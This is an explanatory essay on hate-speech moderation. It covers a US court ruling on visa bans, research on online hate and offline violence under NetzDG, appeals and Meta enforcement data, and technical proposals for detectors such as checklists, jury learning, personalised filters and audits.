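The bans were based on a visa policy that Rubio had announced in May 2025 for foreigners "complicit in" censoring Americans. In December a State Department cable told consular officers to check whether H-1B applicants had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or trust and safety. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026. Its roughly 500 members include the organisations that Ahmed and Melford run.

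Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July and explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) why he rejected the government's defence. The government argued that it was regulating conduct rather than speech, that courts should defer to it on immigration, and that the policy covered only people "assisting or facilitating foreign government censorship". Its lawyer said that someone with no foreign-government ties who merely argued for more moderation had "nothing to fear".

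Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America. He put an earlier decision to revoke a Brazilian judge's visa in that category and called Breton a closer case. But the government had not connected the other four to any use of state power. When he asked about them, its lawyer said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five examples. Boasberg answered that the State Department itself had presented them as the policy in action.

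HateAid is perhaps the most difficult of the four, because Germany's regulator has made it a trusted flagger under the DSA. That gives its notices priority, but HateAid can't order a platform to delete anything or fine one that refuses.

The decisive problem was that, under the policy, a foreigner could lose a visa for wanting platforms to moderate more but faced no comparable risk for wanting them to moderate less. Boasberg concluded that this was probably viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment almost never allows, and that calling moderation "censorship" didn't change that. He also cited a press report that the State Department's own review had found no evidence of EU states using the DSA to overreach.

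The reasoning is persuasive whether or not the DSA is a good law. Someone who thinks European regulation causes a lot of collateral censorship can still object when a government deports people for defending it. But the ruling is provisional. Boasberg found only that the coalition was likely to win, and he didn't decide whether any of the five may enter or stay in the country. The two sides have since been arguing over the scope of his order, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page by the Knight Institute, which is helping to represent the coalition.

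The ruling has not ended the wider dispute. The Wall Street Journal's *European Leaders See New Dangers in U.S.-Owned Social-Media Companies* (2026) reported on 3 December that alleged Russian meddling and tensions with Washington were increasing calls in Europe for tighter regulation.

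## What is lost when hate speech stays up?

Defenders of moderation argue that hateful posts not only offend readers but can also encourage violence and drive the people they attack out of public discussion. If the defenders are right, a platform that deletes less protects some people's speech but puts other people's safety and speech at risk.

The best-known evidence on violence comes from Germany, where about 1.3 million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016 and attacks on them became common.

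### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) combined records of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson and assault, with activity on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They counted the page's posts about refugees in each of 111 weeks and estimated the share of residents active on the page in each of 4,466 municipalities.

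In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks rose most in municipalities with many AfD page users. That alone is weak evidence that the posts caused the attacks, because a crime in the news could have provoked both.

Müller and Schwarz found that during major Facebook outages and local internet failures, surges in anti-refugee posts no longer coincided with extra attacks on refugees in places that used Facebook heavily. Outages have technical causes, so they are unlikely to coincide with a change in how people feel about refugees. Posts about Muslims or the European Union didn't predict attacks on refugees. The pattern also held when the researchers measured Facebook use by counting users of Nutella's page, which is unrelated to politics.

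The outage test is clever, but it relies on few events. Major Facebook outages affected only about nine of the 111 weeks. There were hundreds of local internet failures, but the average municipality had about one attack every three years, so even 500 week-long failures would normally have coincided with only three or four attacks. The researchers could place only about 34,000 of the page's 93,000 active users in a municipality. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* criticised the confident news coverage of an early draft and pointed out that the cause of such attacks is hard to isolate.

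Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads existing hostility, which is more plausible than claiming that it creates hatred "out of thin air". They also found a link between Twitter use and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated that analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed its main results. This shows that the calculations were sound, but it doesn't test the findings on new events.

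### What NetzDG changed

If online hate contributes to violence, removing more of it should reduce the violence. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, tested this using NetzDG, the German law that threatened social networks with fines for leaving up illegal posts.

The study began with 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee", and scored them with Perspective. After the law took effect, the average score fell by 19 percent among the quarter of users who had previously been the most toxic, and by 5 percent among AfD followers, each relative to other users.

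The 5 percent figure is more reliable. People selected because their past tweets were unusually toxic will tend to look milder later even if nothing has changed, just as students who do worst on one exam tend to do better on the next. Selecting AfD followers largely avoids this problem. Both figures leave out tweets that Twitter had deleted, so removal accounts for some of the decline.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a friendlier opinion. The researchers illustrate the larger drop with the statements that "refugee scum" must be removed from Germany (0.92) and that "these refugees" should get out (0.84). The second is less abusive but makes the same demand.

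To measure the effect on violence, the researchers compared 10,080 anti-refugee incidents across municipalities before and after the law. If one municipality had about three more AfD page users per 10,000 residents than another, its attacks fell by a further 1 percent. In the earlier study, a difference of that size was associated with a 10 percent higher chance of an attack in a given week. Until the law took effect, attacks had followed similar trends in municipalities with more AfD page users and those with fewer. The result hardly changed when the researchers accounted for votes for the AfD, general Facebook use and the number of refugees.

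This method compares places with one another, so it misses any effect the law had everywhere. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate-crime figures had followed a similar path. Germany had roughly 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the mix predicted. That would be a substantial benefit, but the estimate depends on the other countries remaining a good stand-in for Germany, and countries record hate crimes very differently.

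The law doesn't seem to have changed minds, since a large household survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. Its effect on attacks was twice as large for those by groups as for those by individuals, which suggests that moderation made it harder to organise violence. However, the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9 percent of cases.

CEPA, an American think tank, reports that platforms took down about as many posts after NetzDG as before it. If so, removals can't explain much of the reduction in violence. Users might have posted less abuse because they feared the consequences, or platforms might have shown it to fewer people, but the study can't separate these explanations.

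The findings are therefore reasonable evidence that moderation can prevent some violence, but they provide little evidence about detectors in particular, because NetzDG relied on users' complaints. They also don't show how much moderation is worthwhile. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say the policy implications are "not entirely obvious", since harm to free speech is harder to measure than hate crime. Müller and Schwarz recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025). Such rules would be much closer to what critics of moderation want than most platforms' rules are.

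### Speech that abuse drives out

Heiko Maas, the justice minister who introduced NetzDG, defended it as a protection for free speech, arguing that online defamation and threats "are silencing people" (quoted in Eurozine's *No freedom to hate*). A woman who closes her account because of threats loses her audience, just as she would if the platform had banned her. The posts she would have written aren't counted as wrongful removals, so comparing policies by those counts makes light moderation look better for speech than it is.

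Suppose the imaginary site with 10,000 comments a day deletes everything it flags. Lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes another 250 hateful comments, but also another 912 harmless ones. The lower threshold therefore leaves more harmless speech on the site only if each extra hateful comment would have deterred, on average, more than about 3.6 harmless ones (912 / 250). A death threat to a councillor who posts every day could easily deter that many, but a stray insult that three people read is much less likely to.

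Nobody has measured that number, but some evidence suggests that abuse suppresses speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reporting hateful posts increased the activity of the users those posts had attacked. They also estimate that NetzDG raised the number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany by about 8 percent. They compared these platforms with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, and Germany with 35 other countries. The estimate is rough because those three services are very different from social networks, but it counts against the fear that stricter moderation would drive users away.

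The study also found little sign of a chilling effect. The most toxic users didn't tweet less after the law, and they and AfD followers both tweeted more about refugees. Some users may still have kept particular opinions to themselves, which a count of tweets wouldn't show.

Moderation can silence people too. Bao and Liu (2025) argue that stricter controls on toxicity encourage people who hold a platform's majority opinion to post but discourage the minority, even when the rules are neutral. Total speech could therefore rise while some groups say less. Detectors make this worse when they wrongly flag posts by the groups that moderation is meant to protect. For example, a gay user might leave a site because it keeps deleting his jokes, just as he might leave because of abuse.

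### Appeals Centre Europe

Platforms leave up some posts that their own rules prohibit. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies that hear disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its staff look at the post and decide whether the platform followed its own policies. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers its work from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Hate-speech disputes in which staff reviewed the post | Reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
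|---|---|---|
| Platform refused to remove a reported post | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |
| Platform removed a user's post | 77 | 35 (45%) |

Among the refusals, the overturn rate was 83 percent for TikTok, 74 percent for Instagram, 61 percent for Facebook and 58 percent for YouTube.

These figures don't mean that platforms wrongly reject 70 percent of reports, because people usually appeal when they think they have a good case. Three campaign groups that focus on hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over posts left up. They were partly collecting evidence of platforms' failures, so they had reason to choose strong examples. If the platforms had rejected 100,000 reports, 1,006 proven mistakes would be consistent with an error rate as low as 1 percent. The true rate could also be much higher, because people didn't appeal most of the decisions.

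The same caution applies to the 45 percent of removals that Appeals Centre Europe overturned, and 77 cases is a small number. The table also doesn't show that under-moderation is more common than over-moderation, because campaign groups can submit hundreds of other people's posts, while a user whose joke is removed usually has only one post to dispute.

The table also leaves out cases in which the platform failed to supply the post. Appeals Centre Europe normally decides these for the user by default, and such default decisions made up 72 percent of its decisions across all subjects. Including them would have made the platforms look far worse without showing that they had misjudged anything.

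Some of the posts left up were clear violations. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many of which compared Black footballers to monkeys. Meta's rules explicitly forbid such comparisons. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of the posts by the time of its report and thought Meta should have removed all of them. The Slovak group won 84 percent of its reviewed disputes, most of them about posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or never checked. A better detector could catch many posts of this kind without anyone having to settle what hate speech is.

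### Meta's platforms after January 2025

Meta relaxed its rules and stopped searching proactively for less serious violations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that this could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*.

In June 2026, CCDH published a study of nearly 8 million comments on Facebook posts by members of the US Congress, covering the six months before and after Meta changed its speech rules. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports how many comments probably broke Meta's rules.

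| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

CCDH applied Meta's current, looser rules to both periods, so the increase doesn't come from comments that Meta had newly allowed. But the figures are totals, not rates, and the later period included the first months of Donald Trump's second presidency, when people may have commented more, and more angrily, whatever Meta did. CCDH also didn't compare Meta with a platform that had kept its rules.

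CCDH used an AI system to find the comments, so its figures are open to the same errors as any detector's. The 36,900 comments it counted as hate speech are less than half a percent of the total, so a system that wrongly flagged one harmless comment in 200 could have produced that many. A constant error rate wouldn't explain a fourfold increase, though, unless the number or style of comments had also changed a great deal.

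Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Both claims could be true, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The measure also leaves out anything that Meta's new rules permit, so people could see more posts expressing hatred of a group without prevalence rising.

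Meta's own figures do show an increase in a related category, violent and graphic content. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to 0.09 percent in early 2025. Engadget reports that Meta attributed this partly to its efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes, an expected trade-off. By mid-2026 the figure was 0.20–0.21 percent, although Meta attributed the latest increase to world events.

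Early in 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, reported to Instagram 253 accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7 percent, according to Israel National News. There was no comparable test from before the change, so the result is evidence of weak enforcement but not of a decline.

404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* describes a 2025 survey by three advocacy groups of about 7,000 users from groups that Meta's rules protect. Most felt less safe than before the policy changed. Some may have been reacting to news about the policy rather than to anything in their feeds. But if people post less because they feel unsafe, their speech is lost in both cases.

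CCDH has good reason to worry about abuse of politicians, but nobody has shown that hate speech in general has surged as much as it predicted.

### What the public wants

Most people want platforms to remove the worst material. In late 2024 Theocharis and colleagues also surveyed about 13,500 people in ten countries on moderation in general. According to Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 79 percent thought platforms should remove incitement to violence. Support was lowest in the United States, at 63 percent. Only 17 percent thought users should be allowed to post offensive content to criticise particular groups, though 29 percent of Americans did. In every country, most people leaned towards a platform free of hate and misinformation over one with unlimited free expression.

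They disagreed about who should be responsible. Platforms were the choice of 35 percent, individual citizens of 31 percent and governments of 30 percent.

These answers make it hard to argue that companies impose moderation on unwilling users. But they don't show support for moderation as it actually works, because a choice between free expression and a platform without hate leaves out moderation's mistakes. People might answer differently if the platform without hate also deleted some of their own harmless posts. Ross and colleagues found that people don't necessarily want to ban everything they consider hate speech. Even a large majority can't settle how much protection unpopular speakers deserve, because popular speakers seldom need it.

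The survey supports the silencing argument only to a limited extent. About 65 percent of respondents expected aggressive replies when they gave their views online, and 59 percent thought rudeness, intolerance or hate was unavoidable on social media. Theocharis calls this resignation. But people can expect abuse and post anyway, and the figures don't measure how many stay silent.

### Would human reviewers do better?

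A detector's mistakes look less serious when it is compared with the people who would replace it rather than with a perfect judge. Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021. At ten seconds per text, checking them all by hand would take about 174,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Ten seconds is also far too short to find out who wrote a post and why. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision, including time spent waiting for platforms to send the posts.

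A platform without detectors would in practice review only the posts that users reported. This would have the advantage of sparing many harmless posts from scrutiny. But somebody has to read a threat before reporting it, and that person is often its target. Organised groups can also report opponents whose posts break no rules.

Human reviewers don't apply a fixed standard either. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta recorded more bullying and harassment on Facebook, largely because it had changed reviewers' training and workflow, and so how they labelled the samples it uses to measure prevalence. Reviewers also disagree with one another and have their own prejudices, which caused some of the detectors' bias against African American English.

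One clear advantage of software is that outsiders can test it by changing single words in thousands of posts, as Hartmann and colleagues did. Nobody could run that experiment on contractors, who would get tired, notice the pattern or change their minds. But people can recognise a local joke or ask a colleague who speaks the dialect, if their employer gives them time. Meta claims that its language models make fewer errors than its reviewers, but those reviewers work under Meta's conditions, and reviewers with better pay and more time might do better.

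Moderation can also injure the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that viewing violent and disturbing material had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Removing detectors would expose more people to such material, but detectors don't eliminate the harm because developers still pay people to read and label hateful posts for training data.

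## Can clearer rules, better models or appeals reduce the errors?

Detectors make mistakes for several reasons, so fixing one kind of mistake may not fix another. Adding harmless comments about gay people to the training data can stop a detector from treating "gay" as an insult, but it doesn't settle whether a platform should allow hostile remarks about immigration. Better models have helped with the first problem, since recent language models rarely flag a harmless sentence just because it names a minority. But they still apply different thresholds for hate speech, and giving them a short definition changes little.

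### Ten questions instead of one

To get around the vague definition, Girón and colleagues never ask a language model whether a post is hate speech. In their checklist method, xList-Hate, the model answers ten narrower questions:

1. Does the post target anyone for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory about them?
3. Does it contain slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise or demonise a group?
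5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it urge others to commit violence?
9. Does the speaker seem to mean it, rather than to be quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

The model receives each question separately, with a short explanation and some examples, so its answer about slurs can't influence its answer about threats. A decision tree then turns the ten answers into a verdict. The tree is a flowchart that software builds from posts people have already labelled.

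For "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country", a model would probably answer yes to question 6 and no to questions 3, 7 and 8. Question 10 is harder, because people who disagree about immigration will also disagree about what an immigrant could "reasonably" feel. The verdict then depends on the tree, and therefore on how annotators labelled similar posts. This means the dispute about definitions still affects the last step. But the author of a removed post could still see which answers led to the removal and challenge one of them.

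A platform could also write the last step itself. If it removed only sincere threats and calls for violence against protected groups, for example, the remark about immigrants would stay up. Girón and colleagues avoided a fixed rule because their datasets follow different definitions, but a platform has only one rulebook.

In 37 of 40 comparisons, across eight language models and five datasets, the checklist did better than simply asking the same model whether a post was hate speech. On the HateXplain dataset, for example, it raised the ROC AUC of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 0.63 to 0.80. The narrower questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the checklist also used examples and a decision tree trained on labelled posts, and the direct question had neither.

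Fine-tuning, which means training a model directly on labelled posts, is a tougher rival. The table shows ROC AUC for the same Mistral model.

| Training data | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, other datasets | Checklist, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| HateXplain | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

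The checklist performed much better when the fine-tuned model had overfitted to one dataset. But this result comes from the model that performed best with the checklist. Across all eight models, fine-tuning did better in 16 of the 24 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets. Girón and colleagues emphasise that the checklist kept more of its original score when the data changed, but this is partly because it started with a lower score than fine-tuning did.

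The checklist is also slow. The Mistral model took about 1.2 seconds per post on one graphics processor, so handling the 500 million requests a day that Perspective once received would take roughly 7,200 such processors running continuously. A platform would more likely reserve the checklist for posts that a faster detector classified with low confidence.

The checklist also doesn't solve the problem of reclaimed slurs. One comment in the tests used the n-word, spelled with a final "a", and described the people it referred to as dirty. The checklist flagged the comment, which was labelled "not hateful" in the dataset. Girón and colleagues think the label is a clear mistake, but they may be wrong. Black users often mean nothing hateful by that spelling, and none of the checklist's ten questions is about who is speaking.

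### Choosing the jury

Even if a platform accepts that people disagree, it has to decide whose judgement its detector should predict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that choice explicit. Its dataset contains 107,620 comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators also gave their gender, race, politics and other details. A model learns from the ratings and these details to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment.

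The site's owner then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings in each and takes the median of those averages. In the version below, the comment counts as toxic if this median is above 1, the rating for "slightly toxic".

Suppose the model predicts that liberal annotators would rate the remark about immigrants 1.5 on average and conservative annotators 0.7. These figures are invented.

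| Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 liberals, 4 conservatives | (8 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.23 | Toxic |
| 4 liberals, 8 conservatives | (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.97 | Not toxic |

Replacing one conservative on the second jury with a liberal would raise the average to 1.03 and reverse the verdict. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows how close the decision was.

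Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. The standard model's error was 35 percent larger for Black annotators than for Asian ones, and jury learning reduced that gap to 5 percent. This means jury learning represented Black annotators' opinions better, but it doesn't show that the method wrongly flagged fewer posts by Black users.

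Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's own annotators. The juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that had already divided annotators. Some of those changes may have come from the new model's better predictions rather than the moderators' choice of jurors. The experiment also can't show that the new verdicts were fairer, since there was no agreed answer to compare them with.

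Jury learning gives considerable power to whoever picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can object. Publication would help, but a site could still choose a jury that suits its advertisers. The software also averages predictions of the jurors' judgments, so the jurors cannot persuade one another as real ones can.

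The method also requires annotators to disclose personal details, possibly including their sexual orientation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grouping annotators according to how often they agree. Its best method raised the average F1 score on hate-speech datasets in 13 languages from 61 to 74 out of 100. But about two fifths of that gain came from isiZulu, where the same three people had labelled every post, so there was nobody to group. The researchers also scored the models against the majority's labels, so the results don't show whether the method preserves minority opinions.

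### Letting readers decide

Personalised filters hide a post only from readers who would object to it, which avoids the need for a common verdict. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) tested one called PRISM in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*. It stores each reader's tolerance for ten aspects of a post, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence, and adjusts these settings according to which posts the reader flags. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to act as a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist, assess new posts against those settings.

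The researchers built profiles from 100 real annotators and tested the filter on 1,702 of their judgements. Applying one rule to everyone gave an F1 score of 62 out of 100, averaged over hateful and neutral posts, while PRISM scored 82. The best classifier without personalisation scored only one point lower than PRISM, but in a separate study that did not use these 100 profiles.

PRISM missed only 2 of the 752 posts that the annotators considered hateful, but it hid 311 of the 950 they considered neutral. At those error rates, if a site had 10,000 comments a day and a reader found 500 of them hateful, PRISM would hide nearly all 500 and about 3,100 others. Gajewska and colleagues argue that seeing abuse is usually worse for a reader than missing a harmless post. Wrongly hiding a post is also less serious than deleting it, because other people can still read it. But if most readers used a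 filter this cautious, some speakers would lose much of their audience without breaking any rule.

Readers seem to want some control. In *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of Instagram, participants asked for ways to choose what happens to a comment after the software detects hate speech, reverse the filter's decisions and let particular comments through. These features would let people correct a filter that hides their friends' jokes.

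The drawback is that the people who receive the most abuse would have to do the most work to avoid it. Gajewska and colleagues suggest that platforms keep enforcing basic rules and let users subscribe to settings maintained by groups they trust. Even then, a filter only changes what its user sees, so it wouldn't protect refugees from a post that encourages other people to attack their hostel.

### Removing learned bias

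Developers can reduce learned bias by rebalancing the training data or by swapping identity terms. Rebalancing means adding harmless comments about a group or giving existing ones more weight. To swap identity terms, developers copy each comment that names a group, replace the name with another group's and keep the label, so that both names appear in the same contexts.

Swapping can make a detector treat two groups equally without making it accurate. In the earlier toy detector, "gay" appeared in 30 hateful comments and 10 harmless ones, and "I am a gay man" scored 86 percent. Suppose "straight" appeared in 2 hateful and 18 harmless comments, so that "I am a straight man" scored 18 percent. After swapping, each word appears in 32 hateful and 28 harmless comments. If nothing else changes, both sentences now score 70 percent, which is too high for harmless statements. The team would still need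 to add harmless comments to bring the scores down.

In experiments, reweighting the training data and discouraging a model from using signs of African American English each reduced bias with little loss of accuracy. But Perspective still made errors on counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, even after Jigsaw had added harmless comments containing identity terms to its training data.

Errors involving dialect or reclaimed slurs are harder to fix by swapping words. A program can't replace a dialect as it would a single word, and a slur that one group has reclaimed may have no friendly equivalent for another group. Even swapping ordinary terms for people, such as "that woman" and "that trans person", can change what a sentence implies, so developers who give the new sentence the original's label may be training the model on a wrong label.

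### Making a mistake less costly

A platform can also reduce the damage from errors it can't prevent. Suppose it assigns these invented costs to its decisions.

| Action | Cost if the post is hateful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 10 | 0 |
| Cover it with a warning screen | 4 | 2 |
| Remove it | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that leaving up a hateful post or removing an acceptable one does 10 units of harm, while putting a post behind a warning screen does 4 units if it is hateful and 2 if it isn't. If a post has a 60 percent chance of being hateful, the expected harm is 6 units for leaving it up, 4 for removing it, and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 for screening it. Under these assumptions, the platform should leave posts alone below 25 percent, screen them between 25 and 67 percent, and remove them above that. Adding the screen reduces wrongful removals even if the detector is no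 more accurate.

This works only if a score of 60 percent means a 60 percent chance, which was not true of Perspective. Sending uncertain cases to people has the same weakness, because models such as MiniMax are often confident when they are wrong.

Disagreement may be a better warning sign than a model's own confidence. Jury learning shows how often juries with different members would reach different verdicts. The checklist's decision tree gave certainties of only 51 to 60 percent in five disputed cases that Girón and colleagues examined. A platform could send such posts to human reviewers, who would probably disagree about many of them too.

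Milder actions, such as reducing a user's reach, also have risks. A platform may use them more freely because they seem harmless, and users who don't know about them can't complain. Complaints about Facebook's demotions often succeeded, so platforms should tell people about demotions as well as removals, and say which rule they applied. A checklist could help platforms give more specific reasons, such as that the software classified a joke as a sincere threat.

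Appeals let speakers supply facts the detector lacked. An immigrant councillor who posted the remark about immigrants to mock it could explain who she was and what she meant. In July 2026, York and McSherry recommended on behalf of the EFF that people rather than software decide appeals, that decisions be prompt, and that users be able to add context.

Having people review every complaint about a removal would be far cheaper than having them review everything. Facebook received about 197,000 complaints about hateful-conduct removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 37 full-time reviewers over those six months. Meta would need more reviewers than that to cover many languages, but a company of its size could easily afford them.

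Appeals would leave most wrongly removed posts offline, because users appeal only about one removal in five. If users appealed wrongful removals at that rate and reviewers decided nine in ten cases correctly, about 180 of every 1,000 wrongly removed posts would be restored. Appeals therefore can't replace a better detector, but they can show developers where it fails. People who understand the appeals system and have time to use it will be overrepresented in that evidence.

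### Audits and public measuring tools

Outsiders need a way to check a platform's claim to have made these improvements. York and McSherry recommend that companies regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and regularly publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. They also want companies to audit outside suppliers. A faulty detector from one supplier can affect many sites.

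Researchers need reliable measuring tools for this work, but scores from a company's tool, such as Jigsaw's Perspective, can shift when the company updates it. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. The text was the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a record of its versions. Someone comparing old scores with new ones could have mistaken the update for an improvement in people's behaviour.

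Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A comment that turned abusive after that point could therefore have received a low score.

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern a replacement for Perspective themselves. Its developers should say exactly what it measures and for whom, document and version every change, and design it to consider the surrounding conversation. Keeping old versions available would allow researchers to repeat earlier studies while developers updated newer ones to recognize new slurs. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the technology is less of an obstacle than the low value their field places on building and maintaining such tools. Until such a tool exists, researchers will at least be able to use the team's published Perspective scores for 77 datasets to compare a new detector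 with Perspective on the same texts.

Access to platforms' own systems is harder to obtain. On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced an inquiry into moderation by language models and asked for public comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design these systems, including when to pass a post to a person
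- how to let models use context without bias or invented details
- how well they handle images, video, audio and languages with little training data
- what to tell users, and how appeals should work
- how to test and audit the systems

The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to write guidance for the whole industry. It thinks the system could lead to fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warns about bias, sarcasm and how the models will behave in a crisis. Its earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, called for continual testing on the users most at risk.

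Confidential access could reveal problems that outsiders cannot see. But readers will have to trust the Board's account unless Meta also releases error rates or lets independent researchers examine a sample of decisions. The Board has called for independent oversight and for the data needed for an accurate assessment.

York and McSherry also want software to assist human moderators rather than replace them, and companies to be open about when they use it. They ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate design choices that favour particular opinions. Large fines give companies an incentive to over-delete that better detectors cannot remove, so legislators have to address it.

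### What software cannot settle

Better data and better models can fix some clear errors, such as when a detector treats "football" as a sign of sexism or misses a comparison between a Black footballer and a monkey. York and McSherry quote the researcher Rachel Griffin's view that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible", but that is too pessimistic about errors of this kind.

For disputed posts, though, Griffin is right. Pairs of annotators in the jury-learning dataset disagreed 36 percent of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Even if a model predicted every annotator's opinion perfectly, somebody would still have to choose the jury and decide how many harmless posts to wrongly remove to catch one more hateful post. Both are value judgments, so a more accurate model can inform them but can't make them correct.

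Some of the missing information also can't be collected reliably. A platform could ask users for their race and sexuality to help its detector recognise reclaimed slurs, but many would reasonably refuse to answer, and anyone who wanted to use a slur as an insult could lie.
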